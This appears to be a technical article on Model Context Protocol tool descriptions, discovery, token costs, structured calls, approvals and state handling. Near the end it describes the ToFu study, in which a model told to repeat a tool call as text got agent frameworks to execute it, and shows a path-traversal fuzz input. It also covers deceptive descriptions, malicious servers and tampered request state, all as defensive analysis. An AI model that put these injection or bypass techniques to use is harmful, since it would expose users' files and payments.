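| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137), undeclared behaviour (931), non-existent behaviour (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing account of the function (3,572), no statement of when to use the tool (2,972), confusing statement of when to use it (1,583) |
| Completeness | No description of return values (3,093), no description of a parameter (1,285), missing side effects (773), no parameter type (14) |
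| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repetition (154) |

Repeated tool names are the most common defect, affecting about 73% of the servers, but probably the least serious. They occur because many authors choose generic names such as `read_file`. MCP requires names to be unique only within a server. When two servers use the same name, the host is supposed to distinguish the tools, for instance by adding a prefix.

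The 3,449 wrong parameter meanings are more worrying. For example, if a description gives the amount in dollars but the code expects cents, a model that follows it will make a valid call with the wrong amount. Some of these cases may be mistakes by GPT-4o mini, and the paper sometimes counts servers and sometimes tools, so the numbers indicate which problems are common but are not exact rates.

To test whether defects in descriptions affect which tools a model chooses, the researchers had a language model write new descriptions for ten types of server. Each new description did well or badly in one of the four respects, while the code stayed the same. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could influence the choice. GPT-4o mini then chose tools for 1,000 requests, which ranged from "Read file." to detailed instructions with a full file path.

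| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% |

A clear account of what a tool does mattered most for the shortest requests, where it added 14.2 percentage points. The effect of completeness rose from 3.6 points to 8.3 as requests became more detailed.

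The model never saw the code, so it couldn't have preferred the accurate descriptions for being true. It must have responded to something else about them, perhaps that they were more specific. A false description with the same level of detail might work just as well, which would help anyone who writes descriptions to deceive.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of real servers, each with five that did the same job. They rewrote one server's descriptions in each group to remove the defects and left the other four unchanged. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time on average, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random. The rate ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

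This is a large effect, but 20% isn't necessarily how often the model chose those servers before the rewrite. The advantage also depends on the competing descriptions. If all five improved equally, each server would again be chosen 20% of the time on average. Users gain little when a model switches between servers that do the same job, unless it can also call the new one more reliably. The experiment measured only which server the model chose.

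### Better descriptions and completed tasks

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers and tested whether agents did better with improved descriptions, which is closer to what users care about. MCP Playground's summary, *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken*, reports that 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect, that 56% didn't state the tool's purpose clearly, and that adding the missing information raised the rate of completed tasks by a median of 5.85 percentage points. That gain is worthwhile for a change to the text alone, but much smaller than an author might expect from the 72% figure. Longer descriptions can also make results worse, so authors should test each change.

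The 97.1% looks less dramatic next to a study of agent skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads when it needs them. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, drew a list of 26 possible defects from 29 online sources and checked 238 skill files against it. Over 99% had at least one defect. Almost any document will break some rule on a list that long, so this figure reveals little about how serious the defects are. The study does suggest that removing the protocol wouldn't solve the problem, since people make similar mistakes when they write skills, which don't require a tool protocol. It also found that defects rarely disappear as skills evolve.

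The best definition may depend on the model that reads it. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) compared two ways of changing tool definitions, adapting the tools' names to particular small models and rewriting the tools' descriptions. On a test of choosing between similar tools, a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama scored 65.7% with adapted names and 45.3% with rewritten descriptions. On a reliability test, three of the four models scored best when the two methods were combined. A developer who writes a tool for one host can tune its definition to that host's model, but the author of an MCP server publishes the same definition to every host. The host therefore has to do any tuning for a particular model, which it can do by renaming or rewording tools before adding them to the catalogue.

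## Capability discovery: finding out at run time what a server offers

Strictly, capability discovery means asking a server for its tools at run time, instead of relying on a list that the host's developer fixed in code. People also use "discovery" for three other steps. The July 2026 revision of MCP has a different mechanism for each:

| Step | What it establishes | Mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
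| Finding a server | That a server exists, and its address or package | A registry, a marketplace or the service's own documentation |
| Learning its protocol features | Which MCP versions and features it supports | `server/discover` |
| Listing its tools | The name, description and schema of each tool | `tools/list` |
| Choosing a tool | Which tool fits the task | The model, sometimes with the help of a search tool |

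### How a registry works

A shop that wants Stripe's server can copy the address from Stripe's documentation. Registries help people find servers they don't already know about. The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and is still in preview. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes each entry as a small file that gives the server's unique name, where to find it and how to start it. The server's code stays in a package directory such as npm or on the publisher's own machines.

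The maintainers intend hosts to use this registry through marketplaces rather than read it directly. They expect the marketplaces to copy new entries, perhaps once an hour, and to add ratings or other curation. The registry doesn't accept private servers, so the shop couldn't list a server for its order database there.

Each name in the registry begins with a GitHub account or with a web domain written backwards. Suppose a company called Acorn Pay owns acornpay.com and wants to publish `com.acornpay/refunds`. Under the Model Context Protocol authentication rules, Acorn Pay creates a pair of cryptographic keys and puts the public key in a DNS record for its domain or in a file at a set path on its website. To log in, its publishing program signs a timestamp with the private key. The registry fetches the public key and checks the signature. A publisher can also log in through GitHub and use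 names that begin with `io.github.` and the account name. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name. Ordinary members used to be able to as well, which would have let any of them overwrite the organisation's entries.

The registry also checks that a package matches its entry. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires an npm package to include the server's registry name in a field called `mcpName`, so a stranger can't publish an entry under another name that points to Acorn Pay's package. The registry has no equivalent check for remote servers. According to the Model Context Protocol publishing tutorial, it doesn't verify who controls the web address in an entry.

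A verified name shows only that the publisher controls that name. A malicious server can have one too, since whoever registers acorn-pay.com can pass the same test. Model Context Protocol's *moderation policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam, but not servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. They rely on package directories and marketplaces to scan the code.

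Some other registries protect entries from tampering more directly. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs, including a directory from the AGNTCY project in which a record's address is a cryptographic digest of its contents. Nobody can alter such a record without changing its address, but the description its author originally wrote could still be false.

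### From the server's features to its tools

Once a host has a server's address, its client can send `server/discover`. The reply gives the protocol versions the server supports, its broad capabilities, its name and, optionally, instructions for the model (Model Context Protocol, *Discovery*, 2026). The reply can show that the server has tools, but it doesn't list them. The server's author chooses the name, so a host shouldn't base security decisions on it.

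Servers must support this request, but clients may skip it and send a tool call straight away. If the server doesn't support the client's protocol version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support. Many clients will keep using the old opening handshake for a while, because clients built with the TypeScript SDK still use it by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

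The client gets the list of tools from `tools/list`, in several pages if there are many. The list can depend on the caller's permissions, so a support worker might see `create_refund` while a customer sees only `find_order`. Since July, the list can no longer vary between connections or change as a side effect of earlier requests.

Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines two caching fields that come with each list. `ttlMs` is how many milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh, so 300,000 means five minutes. `cacheScope` is `public` if a gateway may give one stored copy to everyone, and `private` if it may reuse the copy only for callers with the same authorisation. If the shop marked the support workers' list as public, customers might see the refund tool too. The server has to refuse customers' calls to that tool either way, because leaving a tool off a list doesn't stop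 someone from calling it.

The Python SDK's caching defaults are zero milliseconds and `private`, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. These defaults are cautious, but a server's author has to change them before caching can save clients any requests. A server can also notify subscribed clients when its tools change, which immediately makes their stored lists stale.

### An operation added overnight

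Suppose Acorn Pay overnight adds a tool called `cancel_refund`, which stops a pending refund. In the morning, a customer asks the shop's assistant to stop a refund they requested by mistake. With a fixed list of tools, the assistant can't do this until the shop's developer adds a definition and releases a new version. With discovery, the host gets the new tool the next time it fetches the list, and the model can read the description and call it without anyone at the shop changing code.

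The gain depends on the model because an ordinary program could fetch the new definition but would have no code to decide when to cancel a refund.

The host also has to fetch the list again after a change notification. A feature request on the Cursor forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, describes how Cursor's command-line program ignored these notifications, so new tools became available only after a restart. With a server like Stripe's current one, a new API method may not change the tool list, because the model finds methods through the server's search tool.

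The shop might not want every new tool, though. If Acorn Pay had added `create_payout`, which sends money to any bank account, the assistant would also have gained that ability overnight, without anyone at the shop testing it.

### A parameter renamed between listing and call

At 9:00 the host fetches Acorn Pay's tool definitions with a `ttlMs` of five minutes. At 9:02 Acorn Pay renames `charge_id` to `payment_id`, and at 9:03 the model calls `create_refund` with `charge_id`. Both the host and the server have followed the protocol, because `ttlMs` is only a hint and a server may change its tools before the time is up. A change notification shortens the time the host's copy is out of date, but a call may already be on its way. The call also doesn't identify which version of the tool definition the model read.

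If the server requires `payment_id`, it rejects the call. The Model Context Protocol treats invalid arguments as a tool execution error, which the client should pass on to the model. If the message names the missing parameter, the model can correct the call and try again. The host may also fetch the list again before the five minutes are up. A host that checks arguments itself needs to do so before the retry, or it will reject the corrected call for not matching the old schema.

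A fixed list would fail in the same way and keep failing until a developer updated it. Discovery can reduce an outage of days to one extra call, though it doesn't prevent the failure. Versioned APIs can prevent it, because a hand-written integration that requests the old version keeps working as long as Acorn Pay keeps that version running.

Renaming an optional parameter can do more damage. Suppose that `amount` is optional, that a call without it refunds the whole charge, and that the server ignores arguments it doesn't recognise. Acorn Pay then renames `amount` to `amount_cents`. A call that still uses the old name to refund $10 of a $45 order now refunds all $45. The call reports success, so nothing prompts the model or the host to check the list again. Acorn Pay could prevent this by having the server reject unknown arguments or accept both names for a time. But it can't know how long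 to accept both, since some hosts keep the same list for a whole session.

### When a fixed list is safer

Late binding, which leaves the choice of operation until run time, is most useful when tools change often or differ between users, and when a wrong call does little harm. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case at their company, Arcade, whose catalogue of about 8,200 tools can change daily. Nobody could keep a hand-written copy up to date. Even so, Arcade's customers usually choose a short list of tools for each agent, and the median gateway starts with 30 tools.

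The refund assistant needs only two tools, and the shop has tested both. A fixed list suits it better than discovery at run time, because an unexpected change to the catalogue is more likely to cost the shop money than to save it work.

A host can also combine the two approaches by fetching the list at run time but offering the model only tools whose definitions match copies that a person has approved. The renamed parameter would then stop refunds until someone looked into it, which is inconvenient but better than refunding $45 instead of $10. This check would also catch malicious changes to definitions. However, it would make `cancel_refund` wait for approval, and it can't detect a change in the code behind an unchanged definition.

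### What a catalogue costs in tokens

A model keeps nothing between requests, so the host has to send the catalogue every time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and the cost in input tokens is

*tools* × *tokens per tool* × *model requests*

GitHub's MCP server has 44 tools. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues connected it to five coding agents and found that four sent all 44 tool definitions with every request (*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, 2026). If each definition is 200 tokens long, they add 8,800 tokens to each request, or 176,000 over 20 requests.

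Prompt caching reduces this cost because the model's provider reuses its earlier processing of text at the start of a prompt and charges less for it. With a 90% discount, the first request is billed for 8,800 tokens at full price and the other 19 together for the equivalent of 16,720. The total of 25,520 is 85.5% below the original figure. But the definitions still fill 8,800 tokens of the context window in each request, so caching doesn't leave more room for the conversation.

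The 200 tokens are an assumption, and real definitions vary widely in length. The table gives averages calculated from published totals. Li and colleagues measured the same Alibaba Cloud network tools with different models, which split text into tokens differently. The PayPal figures come from *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026).

| Catalogue | Tools | Total tokens | Tokens per tool |
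| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PayPal's gateway | Over 1,700 | 140,200 | About 80 |
| Arcade's public catalogue | About 8,200 | 1.76 million | About 215 |
| Alibaba Cloud network tools, efficient tokenisation | 120 | 56,000 | About 470 |
| GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk servers | 58 | 55,000 | About 950 |
| Alibaba Cloud network tools, Qwen models | 120 | 166,000 | About 1,380 |

At the highest of these averages, GitHub's 44 tools would take about 1.2 million tokens over 20 requests.

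The caching discount applies only while the start of the prompt stays exactly the same, which is why the July revision recommends that servers return their tools in a consistent order. If a host adds a tool near the start of the prompt during a conversation, the provider may have to reprocess everything after it at full price. Adding `cancel_refund` in the middle of a long conversation could therefore cost more in reprocessing than the definition itself costs.

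Long catalogues also make models worse at choosing tools. Li and colleagues tested a Qwen model on tools from ToolBench, a public test collection, giving it the definitions of all the available tools each time. Its accuracy fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. With 752 Alibaba Cloud tools, the definitions no longer fitted in the context window.

### Filtering, progressive disclosure and tool search

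The simplest remedy is filtering, where the host or a gateway removes tools before the model sees the catalogue. It might keep only the tools the user is allowed to use, or only those for a particular job. Filtering works well if somebody can predict which tools a task will need. If they guess wrong, a suitable tool may be missing from the catalogue the model sees.

Progressive disclosure keeps every tool available but shows the model only an outline at first. Alier Forment and colleagues connected five coding agents to GitHub's server. One of them, Hermes, gave its model one tool for listing and describing GitHub's operations and another for calling them by name. Its completed runs used a median of 70,836 input tokens, while those of the four agents that sent everything used 216,986, or 3.1 times as many. The comparison is between four runs of Hermes and twelve runs of the other agents,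 which differ from it in many ways. Alier Forment and colleagues present progressive disclosure as an idea worth testing and don't claim that it caused the difference.

With tool search, the model describes what it needs and gets back a few matching definitions. MCP's `tools/list` doesn't accept a search query, so developers usually provide the search as a tool in its own right. Li and colleagues' gateway keeps two indexes of the tools' names and descriptions. One matches exact words, which helps with product names and identifiers. The other compares vectors that represent meaning, so it can match "give the money back" with "refund". Each index produces a ranking, and the gateway combines them by giving each tool *t* a score of

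1/(*k* + *r*₁(*t*)) + 1/(*k* + *r*₂(*t*))

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are its ranks and *k* is a constant that reduces the advantage of coming first. The model receives the 15 tools with the highest scores and picks one.

Developers also have to decide where to put the definitions that a search finds. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a host that adds them to the catalogue for later requests. This is simple, but it changes the prompt and can lose the caching discount. *CacheRouter* (2026) argues that progressive disclosure should leave the main model's tool list unchanged for this reason. Arcade's system returns the definitions as an ordinary tool result, and the model calls the tools they describe through a general tool called `UseTool`. The host lists only four tools, including Arcade's authorisation tool, and they take up 993 tokens.

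The July revision favours Arcade's approach for servers. The Cursor user wanted a server to list one discovery tool at first and add the rest when the model called that tool. Servers can no longer do this, because a server's tool list must not change as a side effect of other requests. Hosts can still add tools gradually, because they decide what goes into the catalogue.

### Measured savings

Published reductions in token use range from 17% to over 99%, largely because researchers count different things. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 99.6% fewer tokens when a search returned three of 121 tools. A cut that large is possible only if nearly all the tokens counted come from tool definitions. Li and colleagues compared their search with supplying a whole catalogue of 372 tools and measured a drop from about 506,000 tokens to 21,000. The average time to select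 a tool fell from 55.7 seconds to 6.2.

Partee and colleagues measured whole sessions, in which the model also reads the conversation and the tools' results. They compared tool search with a fixed list of 100 tools, on tasks that took several steps across services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Search reduced input tokens by 17.2% in Codex and 39.6% in Claude Code. It reduced the total bill by 5.5% in Codex, a result also consistent with no saving, and by 21.8% in Claude Code. The agents completed about as many tasks with search as with the fixed list.

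The Claude Code figure probably overstates the effect of search, so the Codex runs are the better test. In the Claude Code runs, the gateway with search also kept large tool results out of the conversation, while the gateway with the fixed list didn't. Tools found in earlier sessions were also often still listed, so the agent seldom had to search.

With a small catalogue, search adds more input than it saves, because every search adds a request that resends the conversation. On short lookups with 8 to 37 tools, search increased input by a median of 22%. Codex tasks with one search used 28.2% less input than with the fixed list, but those with three searches used 32.3% more. Partee and colleagues estimate from a cost model of a typical session that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools.

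### Missed tools

A model can call only the tools listed in its catalogue or returned by a search. In the experiment with 121 tools, the search had a hit rate of 97.1%. If each search succeeded independently at that rate, a model that needed five searches for a task would find all the tools 86% of the time.

Partee and colleagues tested their system on ToolRet, a public benchmark with 7,961 queries and 44,453 tools. Their search put every tool a query needed in the top ten results for 45.2% of queries, compared with 28.8% for BM25, a standard word-matching method. Requiring every tool makes sense because one missing tool can stop a task. For example, an assistant that finds `create_refund` but not `find_order` can't refund anything because it has no charge identifier. Of the 1,181 tools in Arcade's own optimised toolkits, 504 need an identifier that only an earlier call can provide.

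The same system did much better in real sessions with 100 tools. In 304 of 327 Codex sessions, the first search returned every tool the task required. The first searches in the other sessions missed 24 required tool calls, and Partee and colleagues attribute only one of these misses to the ranking. Most of the others occurred because the model had split the task up badly and so had not searched for the tool, which a better search engine wouldn't fix.

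A model can choose the wrong tool even when a search finds the right one. Among 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools, Li and colleagues' search put the correct one in its top 15 results 98.2% of the time, but the model chose correctly only 81.6% of the time. In about nine in ten of the errors, the correct tool was among the results given to the model. The search performed poorly on requests that contained little more than an identifier, because they gave it almost nothing to match. Rewriting queries with rules drawn from knowledge of Alibaba's services raised the search's accuracy from 80.8% to 99.7%.

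A model may also try the wrong tool, fail and give up before it reaches a suitable one. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) tests a remedy in which separate branches of the agent find and run different tools, and the agent then adopts the useful results. With a catalogue of 1,897 tools, this improved performance on one benchmark by up to 14.4 percentage points over the best alternative. Trying several tools is reasonable when they only look things up, but two branches that each try a different refund tool could refund the customer twice.

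## Structured exchange: typed calls, results, errors and state

Once the model has chosen `create_refund`, the host has to send the call to Acorn Pay's server and determine from the reply whether the refund went through. A model can usually interpret a reply such as "Refund processed", but ordinary software needs a fixed format to check it. MCP defines one for calls, results and errors.

### One refund call, message by message

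Order 1042, from the earlier example, has the charge `ch_7Kd` for $10.99. Under the July 2026 revision, the client sends the request below, shown in full except for the header with the shop's login credential.

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_refund

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
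  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": { "charge_id": "ch_7Kd", "amount": 1099 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "shop-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
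      }
    }
  }
}
```

The body follows JSON-RPC, a public format for asking another program to run a named operation. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `_meta` block replaces the old opening handshake. It gives the protocol version, the client's name and the optional features the client supports, here `elicitation`, which means asking the user a question. The Model Context Protocol requires the version and the list of features in every request, and servers must reject requests without them.

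Three headers repeat information from the body so that a gateway can route or limit calls without reading the JSON. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to reject a request if its headers and body disagree. Otherwise, a caller could put `find_order` in the header and `create_refund` in the body to get past a gateway that blocks refunds.

If the payment service accepts the refund, the server replies:

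```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"refund_id\": \"re_51\", \"status\": \"pending\"}" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "refund_id": "re_51", "status": "pending" },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Here `complete` means the server has finished with the request, though the refund is still pending. The client should check `structuredContent` against the tool's output schema. The text version is for older clients.

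### Two kinds of error

If the host asks for a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns an error in place of a result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "error": { "code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: create_refunds" }
}
```

If the tool exists but the refund can't go ahead, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
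  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Charge ch_7Kd has nothing left to refund." }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors from tool execution errors because a model can often fix an execution error, as with Acorn Pay's renamed parameter, but is less likely to be able to fix a protocol error. Passing protocol errors on to the model is therefore optional.

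`isError` is a yes-or-no value that a host can use to count failures or stop a run. The reason for the failure is in free text, so the host's code can't reliably distinguish a refund that the payment service refused from one that timed out. Usually the model has to read the message to find out.

### A call that needs confirmation

Suppose a support worker is using the assistant, and Acorn Pay requires a person to confirm every refund. The server doesn't carry out the call yet. Instead, it returns a question:

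```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Refund $10.99 to the card ending 4242?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
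            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "c2lnbmVkLXN0YXRl"
  }
}
```

The host shows the question to the support worker. The client then sends the original call again under a new `id`, together with the answer (`_meta` is omitted here):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
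    "arguments": { "charge_id": "ch_7Kd", "amount": 1099 },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm": { "action": "accept", "content": { "approve": true } }
    },
    "requestState": "c2lnbmVkLXN0YXRl"
  }
}
```

The first request ended when the server asked its question, so the server doesn't have to keep a connection open while the support worker decides. Any of Acorn Pay's machines can handle the second request. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that before July, a server sent its own request to the client while the original call stayed active. That was hard to support for services that treat each request separately. In the Model Context Protocol announcement of the July revision, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said the new method would let Supabase's tools ask before running a query that deletes data.

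The `requestState` field holds whatever the server needs to continue. The client must return it unchanged, but a malicious client might alter it, so Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat it as attacker-controlled. If the state affects permissions or business decisions, the server must protect it cryptographically so that it can detect changes. The state should also identify the user, expire soon and include a digest of the request's main arguments. Without the digest, a client could get approval for $10.99 and resend the call with an amount of 109900.

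These precautions don't stop a client from using the same approval twice before it expires, so the server has to keep its own record of used approvals. The server also can't verify that a person answered, since the client sends the `accept` and a poorly designed host could do so automatically. The server must not send these questions to a client that hasn't declared support for `elicitation`, so a refund tool that depends on them will fail in some hosts.

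### Details that changed before the final version

Developers may still find examples that don't match the final specification. The table compares the final specification with details from the Model Context Protocol release-candidate announcement and with the earlier error codes in the protocol's changelog.

| Detail | Earlier version | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result type when the server needs input | `inputRequired` | `input_required` |
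| Question to the user | `type: "elicitation"` | `method: "elicitation/create"` |
| Error when headers and body disagree | -32001 | -32020 |
| Error when the client lacks a required feature | -32003 | -32021 |
| Error for an unsupported protocol version | -32004 | -32022 |

Clients must treat an unknown result type as invalid, so a server that still sends `inputRequired` will never receive the confirmation it requested. Even the sample call in the July announcement omits the version and feature fields required in `_meta`, so a server that follows the specification would reject it.

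### Why MCP dropped sessions

In earlier revisions of MCP, a server could give a client a session identifier to send with every request and store data under it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, argues that a server's author couldn't know how long a session would last. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, so a cart would be gone before the next call. Most desktop programs kept one session from launch until exit, so all conversations in a program shared a cart. Almost no clients resumed a session after a restart.

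When conversations share state, a refund can go to the wrong person. Suppose a payment server has one tool to select a charge and another to refund the selected charge. A support worker selects `ch_7Kd` in one conversation and `ch_3Rt` in another, then returns to the first and issues the refund. If both conversations share a session, the server refunds `ch_3Rt` instead of `ch_7Kd`. The Agentic AI Foundation gives a similar example, in which `select_environment` sets the environment that a later `tail_logs` call reads from. It recommends making the environment an ordinary parameter.

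Sessions also allowed only one of each resource, such as a cart or a browser. Alexander describes agents that shop together and need a shared cart but separate browsers. They interfere with one another's browsing if they share a session, but they can't fill the same cart from separate ones.

Making sessions optional would also have let servers vary their tool lists by session, so a client couldn't have safely reused a list from an earlier session. A host that started 20 short-lived agents, each connected to the same 5 servers, would have needed 100 list requests instead of the 5 it needs without sessions.

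### Handles

A server that has to remember something between calls now returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an argument. For example, `create_basket` might return `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model gives to `add_item` and `checkout`. MCP has no special type for handles and treats them as ordinary text. The refund assistant already uses one when it copies a charge identifier from `find_order` to `create_refund`. Alexander points out that official servers from Linear, Notion, GitHub and Stripe used handles before the change.

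Handles solve the shared-cart problem because the agents can all receive one `basket_id` while each creates its own `browser_id`. Handles also survive a restart if the host saves the conversation.

The model has to copy each handle correctly. Alexander says current models do this reliably but gives no measurements. A handle can also disappear when a host summarises a long conversation. Random handles limit the damage from copying mistakes, because a wrong one will almost certainly match nothing and produce an error, whereas a miscopied order number such as 1043 probably belongs to another customer. Servers should still check the caller's permissions on every call, because handles end up in chat logs, where other people may find them.

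Servers also need to decide when to delete stored data. Alexander recommends stating the rule in the tool description, for instance that a basket expires after 24 hours without use, so that the model can take it into account. Servers can no longer use the end of a session as a signal to clean up, but they already relied on expiry because sessions ended at such arbitrary times.

### Long jobs as tasks

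Suppose the shop recalls a product and has to refund 3,000 orders. The job might take an hour, which is too long for the client to wait for a reply. With the Tasks extension, the server can return a task identifier straight away, and the client checks on progress with `tasks/get`. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) shows a server that writes a report this way. The suggested polling interval is one second, and the task finishes after about 30 seconds.

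A task's status can be `working`, `input_required`, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. If the server needs input partway through, the client sends it with `tasks/update`. The server must store the task before returning its identifier, so a client that saved the identifier can resume checking the task's status after a crash.

A `completed` task may not have succeeded. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* reserves `failed` for JSON-RPC errors, so a task whose result has `isError` set to true still counts as completed. A host that checks only the status could report the recall as done when the tool had issued no refunds. The server also has to acknowledge `tasks/cancel` but doesn't have to stop the work, so the host should keep checking before reporting that the refunds have stopped.

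Tasks need more coordination between machines than ordinary calls do. The client sends the task identifier in a header so that a gateway can find the machine that holds the task. A server can return a task only to clients that have declared support for the extension.

### How much detectable errors are worth

Agents that make many calls depend heavily on noticing failures. Suppose a job needs *n* calls, each succeeds with probability *p*, and the host detects a share *d* of the failures and retries each of those once. The chance that the whole job succeeds is

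[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)*p*]ⁿ

For 50 calls that each succeed 98% of the time, this gives:

| Share of failures detected | Chance that all 50 calls succeed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 36% |
| Half | 60% |
| 91% | 90% |
| All | 98% |

More retries would hardly improve the success rate in the second row. Even unlimited retries would leave it at about 60%, because nothing triggers a retry after a silent failure.

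The 98% is an illustration, and the formula assumes that failures are independent and that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Real failures often violate both assumptions. A payment service that is down will probably fail on the retry too, and a model that misread a description may repeat its mistake. But a clear error message can make a retry more likely to succeed than the first attempt.

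MCP gives servers a standard way to report failures, but it can't make them do so. If the payment service refuses a refund and Acorn Pay's server reports `succeeded` anyway, the message is still valid and nothing in it shows that the refund failed.

### Repeating a refund safely

The formula also assumes that repeating a call does no harm, which is true of `find_order` but not of a partial refund. If the connection breaks before the reply to the refund request arrives, the client can't tell whether the refund went through. In earlier revisions, the client could reconnect and collect the missing reply if the server supported this. The July revision removed that option, so the client now has to send a new request with a new `id`. A server that was streaming its reply must treat the broken connection as a cancellation, but it may already have sent the money. If it has, the new request would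 pay the customer a second time.

If the first attempt refunded the full amount, the payment service would reject the second because nothing would be left to refund. The model might then tell the customer that the refund had failed.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one refund. The server stores the key with the outcome of the first attempt and returns that outcome if it receives the key again. The JSON-RPC `id` can't serve this purpose because it must change on every attempt. The core protocol has no field for this key, so the tool's author has to add one as a parameter. If the model fills in the parameter, it may generate a new key for the retry and cause a second refund. Creating the key in the host's code is safer, but a general-purpose host isn't written to handle this parameter differently from the others.

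A handle can do the same job without special code in the host. One tool, `prepare_refund`, creates a draft and returns its identifier, and another, `execute_refund`, pays that draft at most once. Losing the reply from `prepare_refund` leaves, at worst, an unused draft. If the reply from `execute_refund` is lost, the model can safely repeat the call with the same identifier. This approach takes one extra call per refund.

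### Comparison with a command's text output

Command-line programs also report failures through an exit code, which is zero on success and serves much the same purpose as `isError`. Many can also print their results as JSON. A refund command with both features would give the host most of what an MCP server does, although each program's author chooses the option for JSON output and the field names.

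Other programs print text meant for people, such as:

`Refund re_51 created: $10.99 (pending)`

A model can read this easily. But for the shop's accounting code to extract the amount, its developer must write a pattern. A pattern that looks for digits after the dollar sign could read $1,099.00 as $1, and a new version of the program might change the wording. With an output schema, the client can detect an amount that is missing or has the wrong type, though it can't check whether the amount is correct.

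Some failures also get lost between commands. A model can chain two commands with a pipe, which feeds the first command's output into the second. By default, common shells report only the last command's exit code. If an order lookup fails but the command that formats its output succeeds, the host receives a success code.

Structured results are therefore most useful when ordinary code acts on them. If a model only reads a result and writes a reply, clear text may work just as well.

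### Valid calls and unsafe tools

A valid call can be an attack as well as a mistake. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) wrote out a tool call as text and told a model to repeat it word for word. All six agent frameworks they tried ran the repeated text as a real call, which shows that a call's format proves little about where it came from. *ToFu* concludes that a server should never trust arguments just because they came from a model in the right format.

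Their study tested whether MCP servers handle hostile arguments safely. It used fuzzing, which runs a program on many varied inputs to find faults. Ordinary fuzzing mostly looks for crashes, but a tool that reads a file it shouldn't may finish normally. To find such cases, ToFu derives its checks from the tool definitions that servers already publish:

1. ToFu reads the tool's description, parameter names and schema.
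2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, selects suitable checks from a library of 74, most of which correspond to entries in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. For some checks, it also decides whether the tool should reject a hostile input or may return a harmless value such as an empty list.
3. GPT-4.1 writes about 11 starting inputs per tool. The fuzzer then varies them for 60 seconds, keeping them valid under the schema.
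4. Fixed code decides whether the tool has failed a check. For Python servers, it can observe which files the tool opens and which addresses it contacts. For the rest, it mainly looks at whether the tool accepted a hostile input.

For example, if a description says that a parameter is a file path within a workspace, ToFu tries `../../etc/passwd`, which points to a system file outside it. The schema would allow this path because it is text. Without the checks based on descriptions, leaving only those that run on every tool, the number of suspected bugs of this kind fell from about 100 to none.

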